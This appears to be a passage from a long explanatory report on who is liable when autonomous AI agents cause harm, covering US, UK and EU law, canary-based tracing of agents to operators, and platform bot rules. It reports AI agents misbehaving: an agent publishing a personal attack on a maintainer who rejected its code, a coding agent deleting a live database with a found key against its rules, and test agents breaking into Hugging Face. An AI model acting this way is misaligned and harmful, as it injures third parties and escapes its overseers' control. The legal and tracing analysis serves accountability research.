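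AB 316 also has no effect on criminal charges. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, describes it as a limit on civil defendants. The law may not apply to the best-known case of harassment by an agent. The agent, MJ Rathbun, attacked Shambaugh six weeks after the law took effect, but Shambaugh lives in Colorado and nobody has publicly identified the operator.

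### What a target or prosecutor has to prove

The table gives the minimum state of mind for the main claims and charges in the United States. State laws vary, and some require more.

| Claim or charge | Minimum state of mind | How much "I never told it to" helps |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness | Little |
| Defamation of a private person | Carelessness, in most states | Little |
| Defamation of a public figure | Knowing that the statement was false, or seriously doubting it | A lot, if the operator hadn't read the post |
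| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Recklessness | Some |
| Criminal threats | Recklessness about how the words will come across | A lot, until the operator learns of the threats |
| Federal stalking | Intent to harass, intimidate or injure, among others | A lot |

Negligence is the general rule on carelessness. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause by a "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property, as an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the rule. The judge Learned Hand gave a well-known way of thinking about ordinary care in 1947. A person is careless if they skip a precaution for which

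B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose reading an agent's posts before they go out takes an hour a month, which the operator values at $30. If an unread agent has a 1 in 500 chance each month of costing a stranger $20,000, and reading the posts would prevent this, the expected loss is $40 and the operator should read them. At 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $20 and skipping the check would be reasonable. Juries don't do this calculation, and nobody has measured the probability of harm for consumer agents. But some precautions take almost no effort. An operator who deleted OpenClaw's default instruction to ask before posting publicly would have trouble showing that keeping it was too great a burden.

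A harassed person would usually need to sue for defamation rather than negligence, because US courts rarely award damages for carelessness that hurt only someone's feelings or reputation. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that reaches someone other than its subject and damages the subject's reputation, so pure insults and opinions don't count. The Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that a private person must show some fault by the publisher, and most states require only negligence.

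Public figures have a much harder task. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, they must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never saw the post had no doubts about it, so a true malfunction claim would often defeat the case. An operator who suspected the agent was making things up and avoided looking is more likely to lose, since courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as actual malice.

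Courts have decided few defamation cases about AI. In the best known, Mark Walters, a radio host, sued the model provider OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, finding neither negligence nor actual malice. The court noted that OpenAI warned users about errors and that the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Neither point would help an operator whose agent posts an accusation on a public blog with no warning attached.

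Stalking laws require more than carelessness. The federal offence covers a course of online conduct, meaning at least two acts, that causes substantial emotional distress or a reasonable fear of serious injury. An agent can easily carry out those acts, but the prosecutor must also show that its operator intended to harass, intimidate, injure or kill the target, or to put them under surveillance for such a purpose.

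In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court set a minimum mental state for convicting someone of making threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwelcome messages to a singer, and a jury convicted him without having to decide whether he understood how they would come across. The Court held that the prosecution must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker was aware others could regard the messages as threatening violence and sent them anyway. The operator of an agent that sends threats might not know it is writing to anyone, but leaving it running after reading the first threat looks reckless.

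Someone who orders a crime can't escape liability by having software carry it out. Criminal law has long treated a person who commits a crime through an innocent helper as the one who committed it. Liability is harder to establish when the order is vague. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent sends out other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material, though the user's request shows no plan to infringe anyone's rights. The paper argues that the agent's autonomy then shields the humans involved by hiding what they intended or could foresee.

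They propose that courts use an agent's design as evidence about the people behind it. Its goals would help show intent, its ability to predict consequences would help show what those people could foresee, and its safeguards would help show how much care they took. No court has to follow this method. Existing law offers a narrower option, wilful blindness, which treats a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. This could apply to an operator who sets a loose goal because they expect cruel results, then turns off the agent's reports. But wilful blindness can only substitute for knowledge, so a stalking charge would still need proof of a purpose to harass.

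A business that runs an agent isn't automatically guilty of a crime the agent carries out, either. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. If no employee intended the act and the software can't intend anything, the prosecutor may have nobody to charge.

Intent is harder to prove than carelessness, and the criminal standard of proof adds to the difficulty. A person suing usually has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Shambaugh estimated a 25% chance that the operator of the agent that attacked him ordered or approved the post, or that a person wrote it. That is far too low for a prosecution that required intent, and also too low for a civil case that depended on an order. A claim that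 needs only carelessness can succeed under all of his explanations, except perhaps the one in which the agent rewrote its own file, so the person suing doesn't have to find out which is true.

### One false post at each level of involvement

Suppose an agent runs a neighbourhood news account and falsely posts that a local piano teacher, a private person, stole money from her pupils' families. The post stays up for six weeks unless stated otherwise, and costs her $1,000 a week in cancelled lessons.

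| Operator's involvement | What the operator did | Likely result in a US defamation case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Told the agent to accuse her of theft, knowing there was no evidence | Liable for $6,000, and possibly punitive damages |
| Tolerated | Received her complaint after two weeks and left the post up | Liable for at least $4,000 |
| Careless | Told the agent to be "fearless", let it post without review and didn't look for six weeks | Probably liable for $6,000, but not punitive damages |
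| Unforeseeable | Required approval for every post, but an unknown fault published a draft, which the operator removed on seeing it | Probably not liable |

Even if the operator ordered the accusation, the operator might claim a malfunction, and the teacher might be unable to prove otherwise. She could still win by showing that the operator had let the agent accuse named people without checking. But she would probably not get punitive damages. If the post concerns a public matter, as an accusation of theft probably does, the Constitution requires proof of actual malice before a court can award them.

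An operator who neither ordered nor carelessly caused a post can still knowingly leave it up. If what happened in the first two weeks was unforeseeable, the operator would owe $4,000 for the four weeks after the complaint. US courts have long held people responsible for defamatory messages they knowingly leave up on property they control. In 1952 a California appeal court let a woman sue the owners of a tavern over a message about her on the toilet wall, which the bartender had not removed when her husband asked. An operator who controls the account could remove a post at least as easily as the bartender could have removed the message.

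The malfunction claim misleads careless operators most. "I didn't tell it to say that" is true, but the teacher's complaint is that the operator gave a combative agent a public account and ignored it for six weeks. In California the operator couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence. They could argue that nobody would have expected a false accusation of theft, but courts generally ask whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact words were. Language models are well known to invent facts, so this argument would probably fail.

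If the teacher were a public figure, the careless operator would probably win, because they never read the post and so had no doubts about it. The operator who tolerated the post would have less protection. A complaint alone doesn't prove they knew the post was false, but one with convincing evidence might.

A stalking charge would probably fail at every level if there were only one post. If the agent posted about her every day, the operator who had ordered the posts could be charged. A prosecutor could also argue that an operator who read a month of complaints and kept the agent running had come to want the result. The careless operator would very likely avoid the charge, since ignoring an agent is weak evidence of an intent to harass.

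### Fake reviews and followers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has had a rule against fake reviews since October 2024. The rule bars businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It also bars them from buying reviews they knew or should have known were fake.

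A separate provision bans selling or buying "fake indicators of social media influence", such as followers or likes from bots. It covers anyone, not only businesses, but the indicators must misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose, and the buyer or seller must have known, or had reason to know, that the indicators were fake. A hobbyist who uses agents to like a political post wouldn't break this rule.

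The shopkeeper whose agent posed as a happy customer is a harder case. The ban on writing fake reviews has no separate knowledge requirement, so the FTC could argue that the shop wrote the review through its software. To collect civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation, the agency must show that the shopkeeper knew the conduct was illegal or that the circumstances made this obvious. A shopkeeper who knew nothing about the review would be more likely to face an order to stop than a large fine, but buying a thousand followers would be much harder to excuse.

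New rules specifically for AI agents seem unlikely soon. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in new rulemaking, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also told senators in April that the agency shouldn't become the "general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*).

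Ferguson has nevertheless bluntly rejected the malfunction claim. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he told a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that if a person tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what someone told it to do.

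That last claim is too broad. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, complete transcripts contained no order to invent people or deceive a maintainer. Brinsa describes another exception. In April a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a login problem, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's live database in about nine seconds. This disobeyed explicit safety rules in its written instructions. But the agent used only access that people had left within its reach, so Ferguson's broader point, that responsibility stays with people, still holds.

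His remarks are an enforcement position, not law. They also mostly concern companies, and the FTC doesn't generally handle disputes between individuals. A person attacked by a hobbyist's agent would have to go to court or the police.

### "Case D" and the missing employee

An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Current law doesn't apply this rule to AI agents, though a target might want it to, since the target then wouldn't have to prove that the operator was careless. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the employer pays only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. Software can't commit one because it has no legal duties to breach. The article considers giving agents such duties, partly to fill this gap.

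In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) instead tries to adapt the existing rules. The paper's "Case D" is the attack on Shambaugh, which Yao divides into three steps: the lawful but open-ended job, the turn to a personal attack, and publication without review.

To classify a harmful step, Yao would have courts put four questions to the agent's log:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
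3. Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
4. Did the agent do something high-risk, such as affecting an outsider, without asking for confirmation?

If the step was an unauthorised way of pursuing the operator's goal, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client usually isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs. If the agent replaced the goal with another, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for leaving the job to pursue something else. The employer isn't liable for what the employee does on a frolic, and in Yao's scheme the agent's developer would be liable for a defective design.

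Yao finds elements of both in Case D and doesn't put all the blame on one party. The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer, or whoever deployed the system, might bear the main liability if they let an agent publish damaging claims without a review step. Courts apply the rules on contractors and frolics to people, but the paper acknowledges that no court has tested Yao's proposal to extend them to software.

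One weakness of the contractor comparison is that nobody can sue an agent, whereas a target who can't sue the client can usually sue the contractor. Yao would hold the developer liable instead, which works for a company that sells a finished product. It works less well for MJ Rathbun, whose operator combined free software with models from several providers. The frolic comparison also protects operators most when an agent strays furthest, which could reward those who never check on their agents. An operator could still be at fault under Yao's scheme for giving an agent too much freedom, and in California, merely claiming that the agent acted on its own would conflict with AB 316.

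Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers. An agent would have to get confirmation before high-risk acts, show how certain it is about what it tells people, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goals, and keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A user's general permission to "send replies autonomously" wouldn't cover inventing accusations about a third person. OpenClaw's default instruction to ask first would probably not meet this standard, because the model can ignore it.

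The part on records would be the most useful against a false malfunction claim. If logs were missing or selective, a court could draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging. Yao has companies in mind, but the operator of an agent run at home controls its logs, and would then have a reason to keep good records instead of deleting them. Courts can already draw such conclusions when someone destroys evidence they had a duty to keep, but usually not just because a hobbyist never kept a log.

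### Who else should pay

A target who can't find the operator or prove fault will look for someone else to sue, but the platform usually isn't liable. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. GitHub or X normally wouldn't be liable for an agent's defamatory post, even after receiving a complaint about it.

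Section 230 also protects users, so an operator might claim its protection by arguing that the model provider supplied the words. This would probably fail, because Section 230 doesn't protect anyone who helps create or develop the content, and an operator who configures an agent to post arguably does. It is less clear whether a model provider could claim this protection. In a statement published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold (2023) told US senators that existing law would not do enough to deter malicious use of AI, and asked Congress to make clear that Section 230 doesn't apply to generative AI. Congress hasn't done so.

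The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This works only if existing law gives victims a claim, and several legal scholars doubt that it does. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. He has since called for three legal changes to make AI companies liable for what their systems do (Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*).

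Much of this debate is about hacking. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly exploits a flaw to break into another organisation's computers commits a crime, but that the question is harder when an agent does it. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the law professor Paul Ohm made a similar point at a Senate hearing on September 30. Ohm agreed that agents' actions aren't independent of their creators, but said that hacking laws fit agents badly because the laws apply only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. Weil's warning applies more to hacking and stalking than to defamation, where a careless operator can already be liable.

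Even where carelessness is enough for liability, a victim may go uncompensated. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that an agent will harm outsiders. If the operator was careful and an unknown software fault caused the harm, the piano teacher could have to bear her $6,000 of losses herself, unless she could show that the software's maker was at fault.

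Several bills in Congress would shift more liability to developers, but none is law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack, Stanciuc reports. Their bill would not help someone an agent had defamed. Representative Lori Trahan's draft goes further and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act, another draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One Republican supports the act, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

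The argument for holding developers liable is partly practical. They are easier to find than an anonymous operator, usually have more money, and can add approval steps for every user at once. Liability without fault would also give them a reason to reduce risks that no individual operator can control.

But a developer can't see every configuration file, and has little power over an open model once people have downloaded it. Ferguson raised a related objection in 2024, when he dissented from the FTC's order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses is liable for a customer's misuse only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will break the law. The FTC cancelled the order in December 2025. By Ferguson's reasoning, OpenClaw's makers wouldn't be responsible for a harasser simply because their software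 can post.

Holding developers liable instead of operators could also make operators less careful, since an operator who expects a company to pay has less reason to read the agent's posts. Making both liable would avoid this, and Arnold's statement recommended joint and several liability for harms involving AI. A careless hobbyist would still be liable, and the developer would pay if nobody could find the hobbyist.

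### Britain and the European Union

The malfunction claim is weaker in England than in the United States. A person suing for defamation in England doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless about the truth, and public figures don't have to prove actual malice. Claimants have to show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation, and the piano teacher's lost income would help her do so. The careless operator would then have to prove that the accusation was true or rely on another defence. The operator in the unforeseeable case might still argue that they never published the post, because they hadn't authorised it.

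English harassment law differs even more, because a prosecutor doesn't have to prove intent to harass, which the US federal offence requires. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers a course of conduct that the defendant knows, or ought to know, amounts to harassment. A defendant ought to know this if a reasonable person with the same information would have thought so. An operator who had read the agent's daily attacks and sincerely considered them harmless could therefore still be guilty. One who had never looked might argue that the conduct wasn't theirs. No reported English case appears to have settled whether an agent's unprompted posts count as its operator's conduct.

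A German court ruled in June 2026 that Google was liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as "an expression of Google's business activities". Google designs and runs the system that writes the summaries, so the ruling doesn't directly cover a hobbyist using someone else's model. But as in the Air Canada decision, the organisation that offered the AI to the public was held responsible for what it told them.

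The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. For products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, it makes manufacturers pay for certain harms caused by defects, without proof of carelessness. This would help few targets of harassment. The directive covers medically recognised psychological injury, physical injury, property damage and lost data, but not damage to reputation. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include OpenClaw. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025, so a target suing the operator for carelessness still depends mostly on national law.

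## Tracing agents to their owners, and the rules platforms set

A target can't make much use of the right to sue without knowing who operates the agent. California bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, but that rule matters only once there is a defendant in court. No one had claimed the agent MJ Rathbun when The Decoder published *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The agent's operator later came forward voluntarily but stayed anonymous.

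US courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and demand records that might identify the defendant, but the person suing has to know which company holds those records. GitHub has an account's sign-up details, which may not include a real name. The company whose model wrote the post usually bills someone for using it, so it may know more, but nothing in the post identifies that company.

### The attribution gap

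Chocron and colleagues call this problem the attribution gap. The target and the platform see what the agent did, and the provider sees the prompts and the paying customer, but nobody sees both. If a target complains that an agent insulted them on Tuesday, the provider has no efficient way to find the session responsible among all those running that day.

Large companies also have difficulty tracing agents to their owners. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its test. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the attack traffic, and the connection emerged only when the two investigations came together.

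Investigators can already trace an operator in a single case by combining platform records, payment records and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept this, but argue that it is too slow to repeat for every incident, because each one needs a separate investigation across several organisations. Someone harmed only by a nasty blog post is unlikely to get such an investigation.

### Tracing an agent by what it reads

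Chocron and colleagues propose placing a distinctive marker, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it, then asking model providers to search for it. The simplest canary is a made-up reference code. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, would place the canary and ask the providers to search on the target's behalf.

GitHub could have tried it on MJ Rathbun while the agent was still watching for replies. The process would have gone roughly like this.

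1. GitHub invents a code that appears nowhere else and includes it in a reply to the agent.
2. The agent fetches the reply, and OpenClaw sends the text to a model provider as part of the next prompt.
3. GitHub estimates when the agent read the reply, and sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches the prompts it received in that window and lists any customer sessions that contain the code.
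5. A provider that finds a match reviews it. The provider can then warn the customer, suspend the account, preserve the logs, or release the customer's details if the law requires it.

Each provider would search its own records, so GitHub would not see anyone else's prompts. Ordinary operators would not have to register or identify themselves in advance.

This method is fairly well suited to repeated harassment, because an agent that keeps returning to one person will probably read what that person posts next. It can't trace an agent that publishes one attack and never reads anything again. The agent MJ Rathbun ran for six days after its attack, so there would have been time to try the method.

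An exact code can also be lost by accident. Some agents summarise a page before passing it to the model, and an agent that takes phone calls may mishear a reference number. For such cases, the paper proposes using ordinary features of the content as markers, such as a caller's mood, topic and way of speaking. Many callers are angry, but few combine the same five features within the same few minutes. The provider uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise these features, to list the sessions that contain enough of them.

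### What the tests found

Exact codes worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to avoid being traced. The search found every code the researchers put into a conversation or a server's response. Some codes on web pages never reached the model. When another language model extracted the text first, the best-placed visible codes still got through more than 60% of the time.

Markers based on meaning produced more mistakes. The table shows results with five planted features and no attempt by the operator to avoid tracing.

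| Type of agent | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages people | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Reads web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Solves practice hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even a false-match rate of 1.5% is high when a provider is looking for one session among thousands. If 10,000 messaging sessions were active in the window, the search would wrongly match about 150. A stricter rule, requiring six of nine features, cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 sessions, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. The method therefore returns a ranked list for people to review.

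A second marker could shorten the list. If errors in the two searches were independent, about two of the 10,000 innocent sessions would match in both, and the right session would have about a 93% chance of doing so. In practice, the errors would probably overlap, because a customer whose conversations resemble the marker today may have similar ones tomorrow.

These results come from laboratory tests, not a provider's real logs. A language model wrote the conversations, and the hacking tests used only 150 unmarked sessions to measure false matches. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The method worked less well against simulated operators trying to avoid being traced. In the worst of these tests, the share of marked conversations it found fell from 96% to 19%.

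No provider appears to have adopted the method. It depends on providers keeping prompts long enough to search them and answering requests quickly. A match identifies only a customer account, which someone other than the customer may have been using. It doesn't show whether the operator ordered the harm, but investigators can then check the account's prompts for evidence.

### Several providers, or none

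A marker reaches only the provider whose model reads it. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several providers, so an investigator would have had to ask each one, and some might have refused.

Suppose an agent divides its reading evenly among four providers and only one of them cooperates. One marker has a 25% chance of reaching that provider. If the agent chooses a model at random each time, five markers placed at different times have a 76% chance that at least one reaches it. Switching between providers therefore hides what the operator told the agent more than it hides who the operator is, because one match is enough to find the operator, but showing that the operator never gave an order requires every provider's records.

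Investigators can sometimes trace an agent that runs on an open model, because companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI run these models for paying customers and could search their logs in the same way. But if the operator runs the model on their own hardware, no provider has logs to search, and investigators would have to rely on the platform's records and ordinary police work. Chocron and colleagues don't cover this case.

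The paper argues that most capable agents, including criminals' agents, use hosted models because these are stronger and easier to set up. That is probably true of hacking, which is difficult. The argument is weaker for harassment, since writing an abusive post doesn't require the best model.

### Reddit's labels and human checks

Platforms can make some of this tracing unnecessary by requiring automated accounts to identify themselves. Reddit announced such a policy on March 25, 2026. Accounts that use automation in permitted ways carry an [App] label, which developers can get by registering their accounts. Labels began appearing on profiles on March 31, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Apps built on Reddit's own developer platform get a slightly different label.

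Reddit encourages people to use separate accounts for automation and personal use, because the label applies to the whole account. PPC Land (2026) describes a moderator who uses a script for routine chores but writes every comment by hand, and whose account might still get the label.

Reddit may ask an unlabelled account that seems automated to confirm that a person is behind it. Chief executive Steve Huffman mentioned "web agents" as one example and said that accounts that can't pass "may be restricted", Social Media Today reported. He expected such checks to be rare. Shrivastava, in *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human*, notes that they are not sitewide verification.

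Reddit doesn't ban AI-written text across the site, though communities can set stricter rules. Its concern is whether a person is using the account, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer still is. This makes the policy easier to apply, because Reddit doesn't have to judge who wrote each sentence. But the policy works less well for a consumer agent on its operator's personal account, because the operator can truthfully confirm that a real person is behind the account even if the agent writes most of the posts.

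### Why Reddit asks before it restricts

When agents are rare, even a good detector will mostly flag people. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and agents run 1% of them. A detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the other accounts. The share of flags that are right is

(π × s) / (π × s + (1 − π) × f)

where, as before, π is agents' share of accounts, s is the share of agents caught and f is the share of other accounts wrongly flagged. The next table also shows what the same detector would do if agents ran 10% of the accounts.

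| | Agents run 1% of accounts | Agents run 10% of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flagged | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Other accounts flagged by mistake | 19,800 | 18,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 83% |

If 1% of accounts were agents, a platform that suspended every flagged account would remove more than two people for each agent, whereas at 10% the same detector would lead it to remove five agents for each person. At 1%, there are 99 other accounts for every agent, so even with a low error rate, the people wrongly flagged can outnumber the agents caught.

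A second check can correct many of these mistakes. Suppose 95% of the wrongly flagged people pass a check that they are human, and 90% of the flagged agents fail it. If agents run 1% of accounts, the platform restricts 8,100 agents and 990 people, so 89% of its restrictions are correct. These rates are assumptions, and Reddit doesn't appear to have published its own. The result would be worse if many agents used their operators' personal accounts, because those operators could pass the check themselves.

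The remaining mistakes can be serious for the people affected. PPC Land quotes a Reddit user who lost her account after Instagram wrongly flagged it as automated. She sent videos of herself, but that didn't restore the account, and she found no human to appeal to.

Reddit also plans to use reports from members, including comments that accuse an account of being a bot. Some members worried that people would make such accusations against anyone with an unpopular opinion. If that happened, people with unpopular opinions would be falsely flagged much more often than everyone else, even if the average rate stayed low. Huffman's announcement didn't describe any specific safeguard against this.

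### X's rules on automated replies

X's *Automation rules* (2026) require anyone who wants to run an AI reply bot to get written approval from X before doing so. Automated replies may go only to people who have asked for them or clearly shown that they want them, with one reply per interaction and an easy way to opt out. The rules also ban automated likes and any automated activity that encourages abuse or harassment.

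X's *Developer Guidelines* require an automated account to carry a label, name its operator in its profile and link to an account that a person manages. Even an approved AI reply bot may not pose as a human. An operator who copied OpenClaw's sample instruction never to identify as AI would probably break these rules.

A target could easily identify an operator who followed the disclosure rules, but the rules mostly help with careless operators, because someone who wants an agent to harass a stranger is unlikely to put their name on its profile. The owner of a badly configured shop bot, for instance, would be easy to contact and might stop the replies the same day.

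X also makes users "ultimately responsible" for what they or connected apps do with their accounts, with no exception for malfunctions. X can therefore suspend the shopkeeper whose agent posted 300 unwanted replies without deciding whether the shopkeeper asked for them. Even an operator who could not have foreseen the replies might lose the account. This is harsher than US defamation law, which usually requires at least carelessness, but losing an account is usually a much smaller penalty than paying damages.

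Since February 2026, X has also limited automated replies through its API, the interface that other programs use to post. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the limits cover the free plan and most paid ones, but not enterprise customers or public utility apps. Automated posts that aren't replies are unaffected.

### Open-source projects and model providers

MJ Rathbun already identified itself as an agent, so a label wouldn't have settled the dispute at matplotlib. Matplotlib's rule that a person must understand any new code is more useful than a label, because it gives the volunteers someone to question and, if necessary, hold responsible.

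The rule kept the agent's code out of matplotlib, but the project can't control what an agent publishes elsewhere, such as on a blog. Enforcing the rule set off the attack, so maintainers who apply such rules may also need support from GitHub.

Model providers have their own rules, such as Anthropic's ban on coordinating harassment. In 2025, Anthropic's usage policy covered agents as well as chats, and the consumer terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. A provider can therefore close an account without proving that the customer ordered the harm. But the target usually can't enforce those terms, because they are a contract between the provider and the customer. The provider also has to identify the responsible customer, which the attribution gap makes harder.

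### Whether the rules work

There is little evidence on whether labels, human checks or approval rules reduce misuse by agents. Reddit reported in July 2026 that users' exposure to spam had fallen 20% in a year and that its updated detection systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). But the new labels had existed for only about three months of that year. Reddit credited its AI detection systems, and the figures don't separate agents from other spammers.

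X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July, five months after it limited automated replies and three months after it updated its automation rules. The removals show that X was enforcing its rules and that many operators had ignored them. Without a comparable count from before February, it is impossible to say whether the rules reduced the number of such accounts.

A platform could test a human check more directly by sending it to a random half of the accounts it had flagged, leaving the other half alone for a few weeks, and comparing how many complaints each group received. It would also need to count the real people who gave up on the check and left. Neither Reddit nor X appears to have published such a test.

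### Agent identifiers, registration and proof of personhood

Platforms and standards bodies are considering several ways to establish who or what is behind an account. An agent identifier is a credential that shows which agent is making a request. Operator registration records who is responsible for an agent. Proof of personhood shows that a human is behind an account, ideally without revealing who it is.

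| Approach | What it can show | Whether it helps a target find the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, and possibly on whose authority | Only if someone has a record connecting it to a person |
| Operator registration | Who is responsible for the agent | Yes, if the operator registered truthfully |
| Proof of personhood | That a person is behind the account | No, if it keeps the person's identity secret |

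Agent identifiers would help most with disputes over whether a person or an agent did something. In a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, compared letting an agent log in as its user to giving another person your password. The agent's actions then look the same as the user's in every log, so investigators can't tell who acted. If the agent had separate credentials, its operator could show that it had published a post, but would still have to show that they hadn't told it to.

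NIST's work on tracing agents is mainly for companies. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to distinguish agents from human users, connect each agent to the person it acts for, and record which agent took which action. It also asks how to make logs tamper-proof. Such logs would make it much harder to fake a malfunction.

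But the project's initial scope leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which is what a stranger's OpenClaw agent is to a target or a platform. Booth and colleagues say that later stages could cover public-facing agents and individuals' agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and the demonstration was still in planning in November 2026, according to the conference listing for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's advice is therefore unlikely to help targets of harassment soon.

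An identifier also has to specify what it identifies. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers discussed this at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. An identifier might refer to a program or to one running copy of it. Thousands of people run OpenClaw, so knowing only that an OpenClaw agent wrote a post would hardly narrow the search for its operator. An agent may also create a second agent for part of a job, and the record then has to connect both to the same operator.

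Proof-of-personhood methods vary in how much they prove. The lightest option Reddit is considering is a passkey, a login method that requires a physical action, such as touching a phone's sensor. PPC Land notes that a passkey suggests some person was present, but can't show whether ten accounts belong to ten people or one. Reddit is also considering services such as World ID, which uses biometrics to show that each user is a distinct individual without asking for a name. Such a check could make large networks of fake accounts more expensive to run. It would do less to prevent harassment, which requires only one account.

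Government identification would establish the most about a user's identity, but Reddit calls it the least secure, least private and least preferred option. Reddit plans to require it only where the law does, and gives the United Kingdom and Australia as examples.

### Privacy and anonymity

All of these systems could expose people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline needs only some of this information. If the agent used the same identifier across websites, companies could combine records of its activity and learn about the person's health, finances and plans.

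A website can identify an agent without identifying its user. For example, it can check that the agent has permission to book a flight without knowing who gave that permission. Flanagan accepts this but warns that the information that services exchange to establish trust in an agent could still make the user identifiable. Using separate identifiers for different websites would reduce this risk, but it would also make it harder to recognise one harasser's agent on several platforms.

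Some Reddit members said they would leave if the site ever required them to prove their identity. Huffman says outside services should do the checking, so that Reddit never learns a user's name and the service never learns the user's Reddit name or activity. If this works as planned, it protects people who discuss their health or employers anonymously, but Reddit would have no name to give a target of harassment, even under a court order.

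Registration can expose operators to harassment. X requires an agent's profile to name its operator, which gives that name to potential harassers as well as to the agent's targets. A private register would limit this risk, but a data breach could expose everyone on it. Reddit's registration reveals less to the public, since its stated purposes are to help Reddit understand how people use apps and contact their developers.

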